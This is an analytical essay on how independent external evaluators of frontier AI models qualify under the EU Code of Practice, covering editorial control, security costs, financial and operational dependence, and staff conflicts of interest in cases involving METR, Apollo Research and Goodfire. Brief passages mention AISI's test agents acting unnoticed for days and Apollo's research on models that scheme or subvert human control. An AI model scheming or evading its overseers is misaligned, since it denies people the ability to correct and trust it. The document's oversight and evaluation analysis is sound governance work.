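Evaluators take a similar position. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep "full editorial control" and to be open about their methods, findings and access. The letter concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies, an arrangement on which the AI Office is also seeking advice, but editorial control matters just as much for those who work outside them.

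Redactions are harder to judge than vetoes. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model is dangerous partly because of how the provider trained it, and the provider asks to remove the training details. The request is legitimate, but without those details the conclusion may look unsupported. The evaluator could publish a version that marks the redaction and give the AI Office the full report. Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold it from the Office, since Article 78 of the Act already imposes confidentiality on information that signatories send the Office under the Code.

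Some results are too dangerous to publish in full, even if the contract allows it. For example, an evaluator should not publish a working laboratory protocol that the model produced, but it can report that the model gave correct help with a step that stops most novices. A provider that calls even this finding too dangerous to publish is probably protecting its reputation.

The agreement also needs an exception for emergencies, so that an evaluator can warn the target of an attack without waiting for the provider's consent. After its July incident, AISI contacted the software platform involved and other affected parties.

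### The cost to small evaluators

Universities and small groups may struggle to meet these security requirements. A Type II report requires controls that have been running for some time, so a newly founded company may have to wait months for one, even if its staff are experienced. A university laboratory may have excellent biologists but a shared network that it cannot secure. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Expensive security requirements would reduce that number further.

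Providers might not mind, because if they required a certificate that no evaluator has, they could easily report that they had searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Under the Code, small signatories may ask the AI Office for support with external evaluation, but Appendix 3.5 has no matching provision for small evaluators.

The objection is convincing against requiring a certificate from every evaluator. A university team that tests a safeguarded model through an interface could show a written security plan, its login rules and the name of the person responsible for incidents, all of which a provider could check in a day or two. The objection is much weaker for tests that involve model weights or agents with internet access. AISI has a dedicated security team and still took days to notice what its agents were doing. A group with no security staff should probably not run such a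 test on its own systems, however good its researchers are.

A small evaluator could design the tasks and interpret the results itself but run the tests in a secure environment hosted by a larger evaluator, a public institute or the provider. The provider is the easiest host to arrange but also the most awkward, because it would control the machines the evaluator works on and could more easily read the test runs. Shared facilities outside the providers would avoid this problem but would need funding.

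## When an organisation counts as independent

Besides being qualified, an external evaluator must be independent of the provider. The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines "independent external" in one long sentence. The evaluator must:

- be "a natural or legal person", meaning an individual or an organisation;
- have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory;
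- have no such dependence on the signatory's "subsidiaries or associates";
- be "otherwise free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations".

The sentence ends with two means of securing that freedom, "contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". Both are compulsory because they follow the word "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a required minimum. A professor who tests a model for free under an informal agreement would therefore fail this requirement, though she could quickly meet it with a short contract and a one-page conflict of interest policy.

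The definition contains no percentages and no look-back period, so an evaluator that stopped relying on the provider last week may qualify today. It also omits parent companies. On a literal reading, an evaluator could get all its funding from the signatory's parent without depending on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates, which can hardly be the intention. In accounting, an associate is a company that an investor can influence significantly but does not control. The word also has a looser everyday meaning that could cover a parent and fits the Code's purpose better. According to the European Commission, the AI Office may issue guidance on concepts in the Code, so it could settle the point.

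### Dependence and mere relationships

The Code does not define the three kinds of dependence. The table gives a natural reading of each, with an example of a relationship that does not meet it.

| Kind | Mere relationship | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | The provider pays a fee that the evaluator could lose without much trouble | Without the provider's money, the evaluator would have to close or dismiss much of its staff |
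| Operational | The provider's engineers help to set up one test | The evaluator cannot work at all without the provider's computers, software or staff |
| Management | Managers of both organisations sit on the same standards committee | The provider can appoint or dismiss the evaluator's leaders, or veto its budget |

A simple check of whether an evaluator depends on a provider is whether it would close if the provider ended the relationship tomorrow, or carry on with somewhat less work. Different kinds of ties can overlap. A provider that buys shares in an evaluator supplies money and may also get a board seat, which could matter more than the size of the stake.

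A provider can also control the conclusions of an evaluator that does not depend on it, usually through the contract. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has published some of its terms for a four-month assessment inside OpenAI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions.

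A more awkward term bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms probably satisfy the control part of the definition, because OpenAI cannot change Apollo's conclusions, even though it can keep some of the evidence from being published.

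The evaluator METR divided the work in a similar way for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It gave each participating company a private report, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report itself.

### Whether a fee is dependence

The Code does not specify who pays the evaluator, but it is most likely the provider. Suppose an evaluator has an annual income of €5 million. One provider pays it €300,000 (6%) for a biology test, and another pays it €3 million (60%) for a year's work on several models. A strict reading of "no financial dependence" bars the evaluator from testing either provider's models, while a threshold reading probably bars it only from testing the second provider's.

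The word "no" supports the strict reading. If the drafters had wanted to allow fees up to some share of income, they could have written that share into the definition. The strict reading also fits the rule's purpose, since even a modest fee gives the evaluator a reason to want another. The safeguards appear in the part of the sentence about control, so a good contract probably cannot remedy financial dependence.

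However, "no" applies to dependence, and few people would say that a dentist depends on each of her patients. The word "otherwise" is also evidence for a threshold. An evaluator must be "otherwise free" from control, which implies that the drafters objected to dependence because it gives the provider control. A client that supplies 6% of an evaluator's income seldom has much control over it.

The best argument for the threshold reading is that Appendix 3.5 itself obliges signatories to give independent external evaluators the resources listed in Appendix 3.4, which include budgets for computing and engineering. An evaluator must therefore be able to receive resources of considerable value from the provider and remain independent. The list also includes "adequate staffing", and staff must be paid. This weakens a possible defence of the strict reading, that resources for a test differ from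 payment for labour.

The strict reading would also backfire. Only evaluators with public, philanthropic or other outside money could qualify, so failed searches would become more common.

The threshold reading is therefore better, but nobody has set a threshold for evaluators, although financial auditors do have numerical fee limits. Share of income is the obvious measure, and it should include money from the provider's subsidiaries and associates so that a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a large fee among them. The measure works badly for new evaluators, though, because a company's first client supplies all of its revenue. A new evaluator would fail on its first contract even with two years of grant money in the bank.

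A better test would be whether the evaluator could survive losing the client, with a high share of income from that client as a warning sign. An evaluator that gets 40% of its income from one provider but has enough reserves to operate for eighteen months may be more independent than one that gets 20% and has no reserves.

Payment terms also matter. A fixed fee, payable in advance whatever the result, gives the provider little leverage during the test. An evaluator that accepted a bonus of any size for results that allow an on-time launch would fail the control part of the definition, because the bonus would give the provider a great deal of leverage.

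### Donated compute and borrowed tools

Every evaluator of an unreleased model relies on the provider for access, and often for computing power. Operational dependence cannot include everything the Code requires the provider to supply, because then no evaluator would qualify as independent.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) suggests that an evaluator has authority over its infrastructure if it controls the resources for the funded period and a provider cannot withdraw them at will. Under this rule, a philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own resource, while free credits from a technology company give it only partial authority.

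The researchers applied the rule to 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They recorded who designed each evaluation, who controlled its computing power, data, funding and model access, and how independent the African participants were. Only two projects reached high independence, and African teams controlled both the design and the infrastructure in each:

- Sunbird AI in Uganda ran its study on about 20 hours of high-end processor time, which a foundation grant paid for.
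- SAfriSenti, a South African benchmarking project, used its institutions' own hardware and some rented cloud computing, with no external funding.

Teams that designed their own evaluations but relied on others for infrastructure were at most partially independent. One of them, the Uhura project, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic partly with free credits from OpenAI. Several of its co-authors also worked for a model provider.

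The finding is limited because, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests, which builds in some link to infrastructure, and 12 cases are too few for a statistical result. The two successes also needed little computing power. None of the projects documented access to a model before release or to the internals of a proprietary one, though systemic-risk evaluations often need such access. Evaluators cannot test an unreleased closed model without some of the developer's resources.

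Whether the provider can withdraw a resource at will is a good test of operational dependence under the Code. An evaluator can work freely if a contract commits the provider to supplying enough computing power for six weeks of testing and doesn't let it cancel because of early results. If the provider instead tops up the evaluator's credits every week, it could stop a test that was going badly without explaining why. An evaluator that runs all its other research on the same donated credits is even more dependent, because it could lose much more than one client by writing a harsh report.

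If a provider's testing tool wrongly counted some dangerous answers as refusals, an evaluator that borrowed the tool and could not inspect its code would repeat the error under its own name. Using the tool is fine if the evaluator can read and change the code, and can check a sample of the results with its own software. If it can do neither, it is operationally dependent in the way that matters most, because the provider's code determines part of the result.

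### Investors, former staff and governments

Suppose a cloud company owns 25% of a provider and sells it computing power, and one of the cloud company's subsidiaries offers to evaluate the provider's new model. The subsidiary does not depend on the provider, and if anything the provider depends on the subsidiary's parent, but a bad result could reduce the value of the parent's stake in the provider and delay a product that would use the parent's data centres.

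The subsidiary has a financial interest in the provider's success because its parent, the cloud company, is a major investor in the provider. The definition mentions only dependence, but the word "associates" might cover this case. In its looser sense, the word includes a major investor, so the subsidiary would not count as independent because it depends on its parent. In the accounting sense, the investor is not an associate of the company it invests in, so the subsidiary could count as independent. This is another reason to prefer the looser sense.

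A spin-off is usually an easier case. Its founders are judged by what they still get from the provider they left, since having worked there does not by itself make them dependent. If the provider supplied the start-up capital, licenses its testing software to the spin-off and is its only customer, the spin-off is financially and operationally dependent. A spin-off whose founders wrote their own software and have several clients qualifies as independent, though any shares they kept in the provider are a conflict of interest.

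Government institutes are the strongest candidates to count as independent, because taxpayers fund them and no provider can dismiss their directors. OpenAI's reply in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists the American and British institutes among the outside testers it had worked with, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Where an institute's access depends on a voluntary cooperation agreement, the provider can threaten to end it, but the provider still has much less leverage over the institute than over a company that needs its fees to survive.

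The institute still needs contractual safeguards, so the agreement should state that the institute reaches its own conclusions. The definition does not cover political interests, such as a government's wish to see a domestic AI company succeed.

Independence from the provider also doesn't guarantee that an institute can run a test itself. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise, but the researchers found no record of it running a model in any of the three. They found no record of Canada's institute running one either, so national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. Relying on another institute does not make an institute dependent on a signatory, so both could count as independent under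 the Code. A provider would have to check separately whether they could carry out the evaluation.

### Evaluating one's own safeguards

Suppose a consultancy with 50 clients gets 4% of its revenue from a provider. Last year it built the filter that stops the provider's model from answering questions about nerve agents, and the provider now asks it to find out whether an attacker could get such answers. The consultancy has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, but it would be testing its own work and would be responsible if the filter failed.

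The engineering body IET's *Code of practice for independent safety assessors (ISAs)* describes an independent assessment as one separate from the people who design, develop or operate the system. The EU Code's definition has no equivalent, although it requires "suitable" conflict-of-interest policies, and a policy that lets a firm evaluate its own work is not suitable. The consultancy should therefore not count as independent for chemical risks. It could still evaluate a risk for which it had built nothing, such as harmful manipulation, provided that the model's safety in that area does not rely on the same filter.

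Independence is harder to judge when an evaluator has helped to test a safeguard but not to build it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI that stress-tested training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Apollo will now assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control.

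Apollo's earlier work seems a poor reason to disqualify it. Trying to break a method is different from inventing it, and the work gave Apollo knowledge that few outsiders have. But if Apollo had recommended a particular fix that OpenAI adopted, someone else should test that fix.

### Goodfire and ties to rivals

The definition covers only an evaluator's ties to the signatory whose model it tests and to that signatory's subsidiaries and associates. An evaluator wholly owned by a competitor could still count as independent. The case of Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, shows that ties to competitors are a problem in practice.

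Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in the round and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "our investment in Goodfire". SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) gives the date.

According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, Goodfire's first funding round already included money from the Anthology Fund, which Menlo co-leads with Anthropic. A Menlo partner joined Goodfire's board in 2025.

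Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* does not name Anthropic among the investors in that round, though the list ends with "and others". Anthropic probably still owns part of Goodfire, since an investor that skips a round normally keeps its existing shares. The size of the stake is not public.

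On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would evaluate OpenAI's work from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire, which had received money from Anthropic, was going to examine the models of one of Anthropic's main competitors.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, not as an evaluation under Appendix 3.5. If OpenAI did name Goodfire as an external evaluator in a Model Report, Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would not make Goodfire less independent of OpenAI. It might make Goodfire more independent, because an evaluator with other sources of money needs OpenAI less.

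The stake could still bias the evaluator towards judging OpenAI too harshly. The evaluator may also learn things about OpenAI's training that would be valuable to a rival. There is no public evidence that either has happened. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that it is unclear from the companies' announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He uses the case to criticise AEF-1, a standard for third-party AI evaluations, which requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but, like the Code, rules out control only by the company under evaluation.

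Goodfire's ties to OpenAI itself are probably the greater concern. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in 2026 about buying it. The price discussed was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation, and Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

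The offer Goodfire refused does not make it financially dependent on OpenAI, and the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy. But if Goodfire thinks OpenAI might offer again, it has a reason to stay on good terms. Hoping for a future sale pushes an evaluator towards leniency, which is more dangerous than excessive harshness when judging whether a model is safe to release.

Goodfire's role adds to the doubt. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings and will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire helps to debug a training run, it would be a poor choice to evaluate the resulting model. Before accepting Goodfire as independent under the Code, the AI Office should ask about the size of its contract, the state of the acquisition talks and who decides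 what it publishes.

### When the evaluator is a rival

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to an agreement to test each other's models. Despite their rivalry, either company could easily count as independent of the other under the Code's definition, given a suitable contract and conflict-of-interest policy. Both have the expertise and security that Appendix 3.5 requires, probably to a higher standard than most evaluators.

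A rival company that evaluates a model gains if the model's release is delayed, so it may exaggerate a danger. If two companies evaluate each other's models, each may instead test less strictly in the hope of the same treatment. Even an accurate warning from a competitor is easy to dismiss as commercial self-interest. A provider can therefore use a rival's tests as additional evidence, but should not rely on them as its only external evaluation.

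For smaller ties, a rule similar to one used in medicine would work. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, which count a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant. An expert with such a tie may join a panel's discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an AI evaluator in which a rival holds a small stake could disclose the stake and run the tests, while someone without the tie checked the conclusions. If a rival controls the evaluator, the provider should treat the evaluator like the rival and find a second evaluator.

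The AI Office could put these rules in guidance, but it would have trouble basing them on the current definition, because even the clause on conflict-of-interest policies concerns freedom from the signatory's control. A firm rule on rivals probably requires changing the text. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by July 2027.

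## Conflicts of interest of individual evaluators

An evaluator can be financially, operationally and managerially independent of a provider even if the person it sends to test the model owns shares in the provider, has just left a job there or hopes to get one. The Code's definition of "independent external" applies to the evaluator as a whole. It covers personal ties directly only when the evaluator is one person, such as a professor working alone. For an organisation, the only relevant words are "suitable conflict of interest policies". The Code does not explain what makes a policy suitable, and its definition does not mention shares, past or future jobs, relatives or friends.

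Those words also concern only freedom from the signatory's control, and an engineer who hopes to work for the provider next year is not under its control in any ordinary sense. The AI Office seems to take a broader view. In its account of the July 2026 workshop on evaluators, the European Commission describes independence as freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational "influence". A job offer can influence someone without making their employer dependent on anyone, so a policy that doesn't cover job offers is probably not suitable.

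### Shares, jobs, relatives and friends

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. Identifying a conflict therefore doesn't accuse the evaluator of bias, and the usual remedies don't require proof of it. The evaluator can disclose the tie, end it, or step aside from the work (recusal).

Shares in the provider are the easiest tie to identify. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires anyone whom Apollo considers to have a financial interest in a company to recuse themselves from evaluating it. Recusal is often more practical than selling the shares, because former employees of a private company may be able to sell only when the company allows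 it.

A job offer can create a larger financial interest than owning shares does. If an evaluator owns €500,000 of a provider's shares and a harsh report would lower their price by 2%, she would lose €10,000. If she instead has a job offer from the provider that includes €500,000 in shares, the provider could withdraw it over a harsh report, and she would lose the whole amount. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which should make such offers less tempting. But METR is a nonprofit and cannot give its staff shares, whereas leading AI companies usually give theirs a lot.

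Past employment at a provider is harder to judge, because it is also how many evaluators became competent. Someone who spent three years on a provider's safety team knows where its tests are weak. She may also be reluctant to criticise friends or a system she helped to build, or have left on bad terms and want to find fault. Consulting raises the same problems and is easier to overlook, because a few weeks of paid advice may not appear on a CV.

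An evaluator's relatives can create a conflict of interest, mainly through their finances and jobs. Evaluators usually benefit from a partner's shares in the provider as much as from their own, and a partner who manages the provider's launch has a lot to lose from a delay. The concern is weaker for more distant relatives, but it extends beyond the household.

Friendship involves no money and is the hardest tie to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and compares METR with an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks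 the firm's managers should be free of such ties too, because they control the accountant's career.

Gyges's article is a polemic, and social ties alone do not support its conclusion that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. But its point about managers is a good one, because a junior evaluator who knows nobody at the provider may still hesitate to embarrass her director's friends.

A rule against all friendships would exclude most people who know the field, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, where METR and several of the largest providers are based. It seems enough to keep evaluators from judging a close friend's work, while still letting them judge the work of a company that employs a friend.

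### What AEF-1 forbids and what it asks

Evaluators have tried to write common rules themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, and METR contributed to the standard. AEF-1 is voluntary, and the Code, published five months earlier, does not refer to it. AEF-1 is still the obvious starting point for deciding what a suitable policy looks like.

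The standard excludes evaluators that the provider controls, but only requires disclosure of other conflicts of interest. One condition, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is that the provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Another is that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", so an evaluator with a serious conflict can meet it by disclosing the conflict.

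A checklist at the end of the document restates the conditions as questions for the evaluator to answer in each evaluation. One question is whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Because this question is part of the disclosure condition, a "Yes" seems to call for an explanation but not to disqualify anyone by itself.

The table combines the clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes with the gaps he identifies.

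| Tie | Treatment in AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| The provider controls the evaluator's organisation or finances | Not allowed |
| A competitor owns part of the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose it |
| Staff on the evaluation also work for the provider or a direct competitor | The checklist asks |
| Staff recently worked or consulted for the provider | No specific question |
| Staff are discussing a job with the provider | No specific question |
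| A sibling of the evaluator owns shares in the provider | No specific question |
| A donor to the evaluator owns shares in the provider | No specific question |
| The evaluator fears losing access to future models | No specific question |

The general duty to disclose potential conflicts still covers those in the last five rows, but the evaluator has to notice the conflict and judge it relevant without being prompted.

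The Forum has named METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as early adopters. Two of the three helped write or publish the standard, so evaluators who had no part in producing it have not yet tested it much.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

Bak-Coleman's criticism of AEF-1, published on 3 December 2026, opens with a hypothetical case. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the new organisation. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up. He also fears losing future evaluation work if his report is unfavourable, so he writes a favourable one and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the checklist's specific prompts would reveal any of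 these conflicts.

Bak-Coleman's most convincing objection is that the employment question has no look-back period, the time before the work in which a past tie still counts. An evaluator who resigned from the provider on Friday can truthfully answer "No" to it on Monday. Scientific journals closed this gap long ago. PNAS, the journal of the American National Academy of Sciences, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman writes that every conflict policy he has read takes recent ties into account in some way.

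Bak-Coleman gives two examples of past ties. One researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent job there. Bak-Coleman does not show that either tie changed a finding, and neither researcher hid his work for OpenAI, which both mention on their own websites. But readers of an evaluation shouldn't have to look up every contributor to learn who used to work for the company.

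A 48-month period counted back from December 2026 would begin in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nearly everyone who has worked for a leading AI company since chatbots became popular would have something to declare. That seems fine for a disclosure rule, which is how PNAS uses the period. But a ban covering the same period would exclude many of the people with the "significant" expertise that Appendix 3.5 requires, especially in loss of control, which few people have learned outside those companies.

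The checklist omits both past jobs and job offers. Both omissions are mistakes, but omitting job offers is the clearer one, because a candidate for a job has a reason to please the provider, while a former employee may no longer have one. The Forum could easily correct this by asking whether any staff member has worked or consulted for the provider in the past 48 months, or is discussing a job there.

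Bak-Coleman is also right that relatives can create a conflict of interest, but a policy has to specify which relatives it covers. Including cousins would produce long forms and few useful answers. Siblings, parents and adult children seem worth including because a person could easily transfer shares to one of them, as the man in the invented case does.

His complaint about future access applies to any evaluator that needs a provider's permission to test unreleased models, since each has a reason to stay on good terms with the provider. Disclosure would only add the same sentence to each of their reports, so a contract that guarantees access for several years would help more. The complaint about donors who own shares in AI companies concerns an evaluator's funding more than its staff, but a disclosure rule could at least cover the largest donors.

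After an earlier post by Bak-Coleman, some people involved in the Forum had contacted him and referred him to AEF-1 as their guidelines on independence. The standard's best defence is probably its general disclosure duty. No list of questions can be complete, and AEF-1 describes itself as a set of minimum conditions. If an evaluator conceals a job offer because no question mentions it, the fault is mostly the evaluator's.

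The defence is weaker than it looks, because people are poor judges of their own conflicts. An evaluator in job talks may sincerely believe that the talks don't affect her work and so are not "relevant to the evaluation". If she were asked about job talks directly, she would not have to judge their relevance. Bak-Coleman notes that the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is only about a page long, while AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages. He also found that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI and around a third are self-citations. The Forum could have borrowed more from medicine, which has had decades of trouble with industry money.

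### Job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic

One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR to review internal data and interview staff while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic provided the data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

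One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this in the report's section on its process, which Bak-Coleman links to. It also answered "No" to the AEF-1 question on simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate because the evaluator did not work for Anthropic, but Bak-Coleman objects that the question allows a "No" in such a case.

METR met the general duty in AEF-1, and readers know about the talks only because METR disclosed them. On its website, METR also undertakes to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose those that remain. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test that METR gives its staff. They should write down the full details of a potential conflict and what the person involved contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

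This is a good test, and the answer depends heavily on the person's role. Few outsiders would care if the candidate had only cleaned data. They would care much more if the candidate had helped interpret it, and individual judgement mattered a good deal in this assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged a doubling of speed to be likely. When a finding rests partly on how many people hold a view, the evaluator can also publish the count without the conflicted person. If a majority remains, the conflict matters little for that finding.

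Redactions make such conflicts more important. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That aim is legitimate, but the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning on the main points. Readers have to trust the people who saw the evidence, including one who was discussing a job with Anthropic.

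METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. This mixed result is weak evidence against bias, because nobody knows what the same team would have written without the candidate.

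METR could have avoided the question by moving the candidate to other work as soon as the talks began. If it could not spare the person, it could have asked both sides to pause the talks until publication. A delay of a few weeks is reasonable for a report that investors and governments were likely to read closely.

### What a suitable policy could contain

The Code allows many policies. The policy below is meant to remove the worst conflicts without excluding most people in the field. It applies to everyone who shapes the tests or the conclusions, including managers who approve the report.

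| Tie to the provider | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Shares or options | No part in the evaluation until the person has sold them |
| Current job or consulting | No part in the evaluation |
| Job or consulting that ended less than a year ago | May advise on methods, but has no say in the conclusions |
| Job or consulting that ended one to four years ago | Disclosure in the report |
| Job talks | Immediate notice to the evaluator, and recusal while the talks continue |
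| Partner or close relative with shares or a senior job there | Same as if the tie were the person's own |
| Close friend there | Confidential notice to the evaluator, and no judging of the friend's work |

The one-year limit is a matter of judgement. A shorter limit would let people evaluate systems they had recently built, while a much longer one would exclude experts whose knowledge is still current. People should not help test any safeguard they designed, however long ago they left.

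Recusal is difficult for small evaluation organisations. If an organisation has two biologists and one of them is applying for a job at the provider, the other may have to finish the biological evaluation alone. The organisation could borrow a biologist from elsewhere, or let the applicant run the tests while others interpret the results. It should disclose either arrangement.

Privacy also limits what an evaluator can publish. Readers need to know that a team member's partner works at the provider, but they seldom need the partner's name. The evaluator could keep the full details in an internal register and publish only the type of tie, the person's role and how the evaluator handled the conflict. The AI Office could ask to see the register if it doubted the published summary.

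### Evaluators who work inside the company

Personal ties are much harder to avoid in embedded evaluation because the method places evaluators close to the provider. The European Commission defines it as an approach in which qualified independent evaluators from outside the provider get employee-like access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

The practice grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team such access. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices and use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's programme with Apollo Research and three other organisations followed in November.

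Access of this kind can reveal things that testing through an interface would not. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

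That discovery required an internal document, and METR's assessment began before the October announcement. A provider can share documents with evaluators who work elsewhere, so the example is better evidence for deep access than for working on-site. Working on-site probably also helps evaluators find out which documents exist so they can ask for them, since an engineer may mention one only in casual conversation.

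Informal contact with the provider's staff can weaken an embedded evaluator's judgement. After six months, she will probably like some of the people whose work she assesses, and she will need their help to find her way around the systems. She may also come to share the company's view of which risks are serious. None of this involves money, so rules on shares and fees won't prevent it. The provider's managers will also have watched her work for half a year and could consider her for a job, which may give her a reason to please them.

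### The open letter's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, which now has more than 200 signatories, sets conditions for these arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. That should help against misplaced loyalty, since four separate teams are less likely than one to adopt the same company's assumptions. On independence, an embedded organisation must at a minimum:

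- not be owned or governed by an AI company at the frontier;
- have no other significant commercial business with such companies;
- accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

All three apply to organisations. For individuals, the letter includes only a request that evaluators disclose and mitigate potential conflicts, with no rule on former employees or job offers. An evaluator could therefore meet every minimum condition even if half its embedded team joined the provider soon after the report came out.

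The letter addresses retaliation better. It says that companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, that evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and that their funding should continue after a harsh report. Withdrawing access is presumably also retaliation, but the letter does not list it. Without an explicit promise on access, Bak-Coleman's worry about future evaluations remains.

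Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at its own discretion. An individual evaluator who annoys the provider could therefore lose both their access and a possible future employer, while a bank supervisor who annoys the bank would keep their job and their position in the bank.

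### Rotation and cooling-off periods

The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. In its call for participants, it raises two possible safeguards for individuals: rotation, which replaces evaluators after a set time, and cooling-off periods, during which people may not move between the evaluator and the provider. It cites a white paper by the research organisation GovAI as an example of the approach, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* and the Forum's letter as illustrations of what a proposal could cover.

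Rotation limits how long evaluators have to develop loyalty to a provider, but it also loses knowledge. Suppose a newcomer needs a month to learn a provider's systems. If the evaluator replaces its whole team every four months, it loses a quarter of its working time. If it replaces two people in a team of six every six months, each person stays for 18 months and spends about 6% of that time learning. The second schedule also leaves four people who can show the newcomers where to look. This schedule seems clearly better for a permanent team, while a four-month assessment such as Apollo's hardly needs rotation.

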